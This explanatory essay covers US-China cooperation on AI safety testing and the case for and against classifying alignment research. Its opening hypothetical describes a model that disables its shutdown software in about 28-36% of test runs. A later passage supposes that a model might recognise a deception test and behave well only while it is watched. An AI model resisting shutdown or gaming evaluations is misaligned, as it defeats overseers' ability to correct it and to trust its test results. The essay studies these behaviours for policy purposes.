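The researchers first agree on a precise question. "Does the model resist shutdown?" is too vague, so they choose one model, give it the same task and warning in every run, and record whether the shutdown software still works at the end. They also write down the model's settings and the instructions it receives, because two slightly different versions of "please finish your work" could produce different behaviour.

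Lawyers at both universities then check whether the project is legal. The American university has to screen its partner and review export controls. These checks are easier if the project uses a model that anyone can download and leaves out weapons and hacking. The teams also agree that they will publish whatever they find and that neither can veto the paper. If they discover a serious flaw in the model, they will tell its developer before publishing.

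Each team runs the test 400 times on its own isolated computers, so neither needs access to the other's network. Before they compare results, each publishes a *hash* of its data, a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data changes. If a team altered its results after seeing its partner's, they would no longer match the hash it had published.

The Shanghai team reports that the model disabled the software in 36% of runs, and the Berkeley team reports 28%. With 400 runs each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 percentage points, so the teams probably did something differently. With only 100 runs each, chance could easily have produced an 8-point gap, and the teams would have learned much less.

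To find the cause, each team marks the other's transcripts as well as its own:

| Where the test ran | Marked by the Shanghai team | Marked by the Berkeley team |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 36% | 29% |
| Berkeley | 35% | 28% |

The model behaved almost identically in both places, and seven of the eight points of difference come from how the teams marked the transcripts. When the teams read the disputed transcripts together, they find that the model sometimes wrote a command to disable the software but mistyped it, so the command failed. Only the Shanghai team had counted these attempts.

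The two laboratories decide to report failed attempts separately from successes. Under this rule, the model succeeded in 29% of runs in Shanghai and 28% in Berkeley, and tried and failed in another 7% in both places. The paper includes the test software, all the transcripts and the original disagreement, so a third laboratory can repeat the work and avoid the same mistake.

This modest project would meet one need of mutual recognition, because regulators in both countries would know that a score of 29% means the same thing whichever laboratory produced it. Official testers could next run the procedure on their own country's closed models and exchange only the scores. This would require more trust, because neither side could download the other's models to check the scores.

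Agreement between the teams wouldn't prove that the test works, because the model might recognise it and behave differently in ordinary use. Both teams would then make the same error. They could check for this by asking a third group to design a less obvious version. The Berkeley team needed the Chinese partner to expose the ambiguous marking rule, though it could have tested the model alone. A Chinese regulator is also more likely to trust a test that Chinese researchers helped to design.

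### Delay, broken promises and leverage

Sceptics doubt that any of this justifies talks with Beijing. Some American critics, as Kimmel describes them, think China has good reason to prolong negotiations as long as possible and concede very little. While the talks continue, both governments can look responsible without changing anything. Either might also want an AI agreement simply to have a success to announce from a difficult summit.

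The government talks since 2024 fit this description fairly well. It's less clear that they have delayed American policy. NDTV reported that the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen summit. Talks would do more harm if officials postponed domestic safety rules in the hope of a joint agreement. A government could reduce this risk by continuing to work on its own rules during the talks.

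Critics also point to promises that nobody could enforce. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for their companies. According to Kimmel, the agreement was short-lived because neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. A promise to share all important safety findings would have the same weakness, since neither government could tell what the other was withholding. The project in Shanghai and Berkeley is easier to check. If one team doesn't deliver its transcripts, the other notices at once and has lost only a few months' work.

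A government can also cancel talks to punish the other side for something unrelated. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on climate change and several others on military matters and law enforcement. Emergency arrangements can fail in the same way. In 2023, when the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart about a Chinese balloon over America, using a line the two countries had set up for crises, the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

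The new AI dialogue may be especially exposed to this because it is part of the trade consultations. Kimmel would keep disputes over export controls in economic channels and discuss shared dangers separately, but Bessent and He oversee both. China was threatening countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Either side could offer or withhold progress on AI safety to win a concession on chips.

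Kimmel accepts many of the critics' complaints but doesn't think they make cooperation pointless. The two countries will never agree on censorship, so he wants Washington to develop its own countermeasures on that issue and cooperate where a danger threatens both. Moving research to universities would offer some protection from diplomatic quarrels, but not much if the Chinese state ordered its universities to stop or American officials made the partnership illegal. A project that publishes its methods early would at least leave something useful behind if it were stopped.

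### China's fear of containment

Chinese officials also have reason to be suspicious. Some American proposals would have both countries declare their computing power and pause the training of more advanced models. Kimmel discusses one called Plan A, which envisages a pause by 2029. He says Beijing may see such a deal as a hidden attempt to contain China, because pausing while China is behind would preserve the American lead. He compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be trying to catch up with the United States before negotiating limits.

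American export controls strengthen this suspicion. In an editorial on 12 November, China Daily said the United States contradicted itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman gave that warning in early December. The newest American rules stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models.

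American officials are open about wanting to stay ahead. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent stressed that cooperation on military safeguards wouldn't stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. These officials can consistently argue that a country may compete for the best chips and still want its rival to prevent accidents, but that argument gives Chinese officials little reason to believe that a particular safety proposal has no competitive purpose.

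The suspicion affects some research much more than other research. A joint study of how to stop terrorists from misusing AI doesn't require China to reveal its computing power or slow down. Joint research on verification could be much harder to agree on, even though it reveals few secrets, because better methods for measuring computing power would make a limit on Chinese training easier to enforce. Researchers might reduce this worry by testing the methods on American data centres first. The United States would show that it was willing to accept the same inspections, but it would have to let Chinese engineers learn something about its facilities.

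Gulf News reports that Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. If these take effect, Chinese and American researchers may need permission from both governments to test such a tool together.

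## Should governments classify alignment research?

Universities in two rival states could not test a model together if either government had classified the methods. Only people with a security clearance may see classified information, and leaking it can mean prison. Governments already classify research on weapons and codebreaking. Whether they should also classify alignment research depends partly on who does it, since most of it now takes place in companies and universities.

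### The case for secrecy

Suppose the American government ran the country's most advanced AI project. Its engineers would align each model partly by training it, so a full account of their method would describe the examples they used, the behaviour they rewarded and the faults they found. A Chinese developer could use that account to build a more capable model as well as a safer one.

Published alignment research could help an attacker. A spy who knew how engineers watched for sabotage could plan ways to avoid detection. If an army used the model, an enemy who knew which tricks still fooled the model could try them in a war. Even papers that seem harmless separately might together reveal a developer's total computing power, if one gave the amount needed for monitoring and another gave that amount as a share of the total.

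Supporters of secrecy can also argue that it makes AI safer. A country with a long lead has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, while a country with a rival close behind may not dare to stop. If publishing alignment research shortens the lead, it could take away time that the leader needs for alignment.

### What Aschenbrenner says

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known argument for locking down American AI laboratories. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues for protecting model weights and "algorithmic secrets". His examples of these secrets are new ways of training more capable models, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He thinks these secrets could be worth as much to China as ten times more computing power, and that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to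 know the details of any one breakthrough.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) doesn't include alignment methods among his examples of research to keep secret. He covers alignment in a separate chapter, where he calls it an unsolved problem that far too few people are working on. There he discusses published research on interpretability and on using AI to supervise other AI, and doesn't propose classifying any of it.

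His security measures would nevertheless cover alignment researchers. He wants "all research personnel" to work in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling secret information, with strict limits on what they can learn about each other's work. He also points out that safety researchers invented RLHF, which made chatbots commercially successful. An official who accepted both points could reasonably conclude that the next such invention should be secret too, though this goes further than his own argument.

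In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take over development of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. Allies would join through a pact modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Britain and the United States to pool their work on nuclear weapons. He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close. Once the United States was clearly winning, he would offer China a deal that included safety rules and a share of the peaceful benefits. He therefore doesn't oppose sharing with China permanently, but it might come after the most dangerous period.

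Aschenbrenner's main historical example is a 1940 measurement by the physicist Enrico Fermi, which suggested that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish it. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, ruled it out and chose heavy water, a choice he says doomed their bomb project. The historian Mark Walker has questioned this account, arguing that German officials learned that purer graphite would work but thought it too expensive.

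Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the graphite, the example supports secrecy about capability much better than secrecy about alignment. Fermi's silence helped because it made a German bomb less likely. Silence about an alignment method might leave China just as able to build a powerful system but less able to control it.

In the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Patel raised a different objection: several groups often invent the same thing at about the same time. Aschenbrenner replied that even six months would make a huge difference. That might justify keeping a training method secret for a short time, if it would stay secret for six months.

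### Later proposals

Public proposals to classify alignment research specifically are hard to find, even among people who expect a national AI project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses how to secure such a project and warns that existing supply chains could let China plant hidden "trojan horses" in the project's data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under direct government control. The first of its four priorities is to keep assessing how hard alignment is, which would be more difficult if the project cut itself off from outside researchers.

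In late 2026, the United States still left developing advanced AI to private companies. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI could match people at most intellectual work by 2027. If such systems are further off, governments have less reason to accept the drawbacks of secrecy now.

### What American law could reach

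Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the US government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The order also protects basic scientific research from classification unless it is clearly related to national security. Alignment work done for a national project or under a defence contract could therefore qualify for classification, but a university's privately funded paper would not.

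The rule for nuclear weapons information is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is *restricted data* from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. In 1979, a judge relied on the act to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. To treat alignment methods this way, Congress would have to pass a new law, which courts might strike down because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance.

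The patent office can order inventors to keep a patent application secret, even if they paid for the work themselves. That would do little to restrict alignment research, since researchers can publish a method without trying to patent it.

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. An engineer who explains a controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California may need a licence, just as if she had sent it to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule. Published information and fundamental research intended for publication are generally exempt.

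This exemption reflects National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. It directs agencies to leave the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to control them through classification if national security requires it. Fundamental research here means work that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, not a company's proprietary research. The directive therefore gives a professor at Berkeley much more protection than an engineer at OpenAI. Because it is only a presidential policy, a later president could replace it without asking Congress.

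### What Chinese law could reach

Under China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, state secrets can include scientific and technological information even if the government doesn't own it. The revised law also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. A researcher at a state-backed laboratory may struggle to tell in advance which results these rules cover.

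Under separate rules, a company needs approval from China's internet regulator to send "important data" abroad, although the regulator said in 2024 that companies could assume their data wasn't important unless the authorities had told them or announced that it was. Since 2018, state-funded scientists who need to give data to a foreign journal have had to submit it to their own institution first. China also requires licences to export certain technologies, which since 2020 have included some AI for speech and for personalised recommendations.

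| Rule | What it could restrict | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | Alignment work that the government owns or controls | Private research |
| US restricted data | Nuclear weapons information | Alignment methods in general |
| US invention secrecy | Patent applications | Methods that nobody tries to patent |
| US export controls | Unpublished technology on the control list | Published papers and most university research |
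| Chinese state secrets | Scientific work that an authorised body classifies | Papers that nobody has classified |
| Chinese data rules | Important data and large collections of personal data | A method described without the data |
| Chinese technology controls | Technologies on the export list | Technologies not on the list |

Chinese law gives officials more power over private research and gives researchers fewer ways to challenge them in court. In practice, neither government blocks publication of ordinary alignment papers, such as Peking University's *Safe RLHF*.

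### What secrecy would cost

A secret project would have fewer people looking for its mistakes. Suppose a new alignment method has a serious flaw that the project's own staff have a 60% chance of finding. If they publish the method and ten outside groups each have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that everyone misses it falls from 40% to about 14%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups work independently. The benefit would be smaller if outsiders tended to miss the same flaws as the staff or couldn't test the method on a good enough model.

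AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a small group running a secret project would probably end up with superhuman AI that it wrongly believed was aligned. This is only a forecast, but people who have staked their careers on a project have a motive to believe good news about it, and a secret project would have few outsiders to contradict them.

Other developers would also repeat mistakes that the project had already found. If the project discovered that a popular test for deception gave false reassurance and then classified the discovery, American start-ups, British testers and Chinese laboratories would keep trusting the test. A secrecy rule aimed at China would withhold the warning from everyone without a clearance, including people the government wanted to help. Allied governments might receive it through an intelligence agreement, but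 their universities and companies would need clearances too.

Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Aschenbrenner told Patel that researchers wouldn't sign up for a government project today, though he expects many to change their minds once they see what is at stake. Even then, American security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many of the best AI researchers grew up elsewhere. Academics who need publications to advance their careers would have another reason not to join.

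Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow research by 10%, but argues that the United States would do better to work at 90% speed and keep its advantage than to lose the whole advantage to theft. This is persuasive for methods that are valuable because rivals don't have them. But an alignment method still protects Americans after a Chinese developer copies it, so theft wouldn't destroy all of its value, and the slowdown might not be worth it.

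### The attempt to restrict cryptography

The American government tried to hold back civilian cryptography research in the 1970s, when academics began making discoveries in the field. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described *public-key cryptography*, in which anyone can encode a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decode it. The next year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a practical version, now known as RSA.

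The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had reason to worry about codes it couldn't break. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' society IEEE as a private member, warning that publishing work on such codes might break weapons export rules. Hellman and his colleagues still presented their papers at a conference that October, though on legal advice Hellman spoke in place of his students. In 1978, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a coding device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it within months after protests.

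Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, had already discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but the Americans still found the same ideas a few years after the British did, which supports Patel's point about simultaneous invention. The technique now protects online banking and shopping across the world.

Secrecy about AI is less hopeless than the comparison with cryptography suggests. A mathematician could invent a code on paper and test it on a modest computer, but testing an alignment method on the most advanced models requires access that a few companies control. Secrets might therefore last longer in AI, although Chinese developers have models only months behind the most advanced ones.

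In one respect, the case for publishing alignment methods is stronger than the case for publishing codes was. Every foreign government that adopted better codes made the NSA's work harder, but a rival that prevents an AI accident may protect Americans too.

Alignment researchers have one reason for secrecy that cryptographers don't. A model trained on a detailed description of a test for deception might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Developers could reduce this risk without government classification by leaving such descriptions out of the training data or keeping the exact test questions private.

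### Did security rules reduce work with China?

Governments have also tried to discourage collaboration on sensitive research without classifying the research, by making researchers disclose foreign ties and by restricting funding and visas. If these measures worked, Chinese scientists' work with foreigners should have fallen most in fields with military uses. Wagner checked this in *The Securitization of Science* (2026) using Scopus, a large database of scientific publications.

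Wagner, a professor at Ohio State University, sorted fields by their closeness to military technology and measured the share of Chinese papers that had a foreign co-author. After 2018 the share fell in every field, but it fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, engineering and physics, compared with 8 to 24 points in less sensitive fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. Wagner concludes that researchers gave up their less valuable foreign partnerships and kept the ones that mattered most to their work.

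The number of papers with foreign co-authors still grew, from about 140,000 in 2018 to about 230,000 in 2025, by Wagner's figures. Papers with only Chinese authors grew faster, from about 464,000 to 1.08 million, as China's total output rose from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million.

Wagner also compared the language of about 9,000 computer science papers with Chinese authors from before and after 2018. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the later sample, and "jamming" became half as common even as its use rose sharply worldwide. Authors may have been avoiding words that attract attention. However, use of the full set of military-related terms grew by 122% in the Chinese papers and by 86% worldwide, because words such as "drone" became far more frequent. The evidence that authors disguised sensitive work is therefore weak.

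The study is a conference draft with some inconsistencies. It reports 54% growth in Chinese papers, but its totals imply about 117%, and the years and number of fields vary between sections. Comparing percentage points can also mislead, since a 3-point fall from 15% to 12% is proportionally as large as a 10-point fall from 50% to 40%.

The data cover China's partnerships with all countries, not just the United States, and computer science is far broader than alignment. Wagner acknowledges that the study can't isolate the effect of any policy or detect partnerships that never began, and it can't cover secret research. The study gives some reason to doubt that vague pressure will single out the most sensitive work, but it can't show what classification would do, because a classified project could forbid its staff to publish with Chinese colleagues.

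### When companies keep their own secrets

Alignment research may stay private even if governments don't classify it. Situational Awareness reports that the leading laboratories had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024. They did so for commercial reasons, without a government order.

Company secrecy is easier to reverse than government classification. An executive can decide to publish a safety method and have it online within a week. Companies can also show a method to a competitor or an outside tester under a private agreement, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do with some safety information. If the method were classified, each recipient would need a clearance and officials would have to approve the exchange. An employee who revealed it to warn the public could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

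Companies have less reason than governments to consider what the public needs. A firm may hide a safety method because it helps to sell a product, or hide a failure because it is embarrassing. Rather than classify safety findings, a government could address this by requiring companies to disclose some of them.

### Delay, review and partial publication

A developer could publish its alignment methods after a delay. Suppose an American company develops a method for detecting deception in January, and Chinese developers will release similarly capable models in July. If the company publishes in April, the Chinese developers have three months to apply the method before release, but if it waits until the following January, their models will already be in use without it. A delay of a few months could protect some of the company's lead, but it needs a fixed end date, because otherwise the company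 could justify extending it with each new model.

Governments could instead ask to review papers before publication. After the disputes over cryptography, a group of academics and officials proposed in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not require them. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented. In December 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of how researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board approved revised versions of the papers the following March, and the journals published them.

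Review before publication works best when few papers need it. Alignment researchers publish so often that reviewers could take longer to clear a paper than a rival would take to reproduce it. A security official may also be too cautious, since people will blame the official for a leak but probably won't realize that a withheld paper could have prevented an accident. Reviewers who understand alignment would be more likely to see what is lost by withholding a paper.

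The other possibility is to publish the method but keep the details of the company's best model secret, much as cryptographers publish an encryption algorithm and hide only the key. In the deception example, the company could demonstrate its method on an open-weight model and release the software and results. It would withhold its own model's weights, its training data and the test questions it planned to reuse.

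A Chinese laboratory could then repeat the experiment, and independent researchers could look for flaws. Neither group could check whether the method also worked on the company's secret model, but a government institute could test that and announce the result. This approach suits interpretability and testing methods better than a new form of alignment training that makes every model more capable. For that kind of training, briefly delaying publication would protect the lead better, because rivals could use the published recipe on their own models without knowing anything else about the company's.
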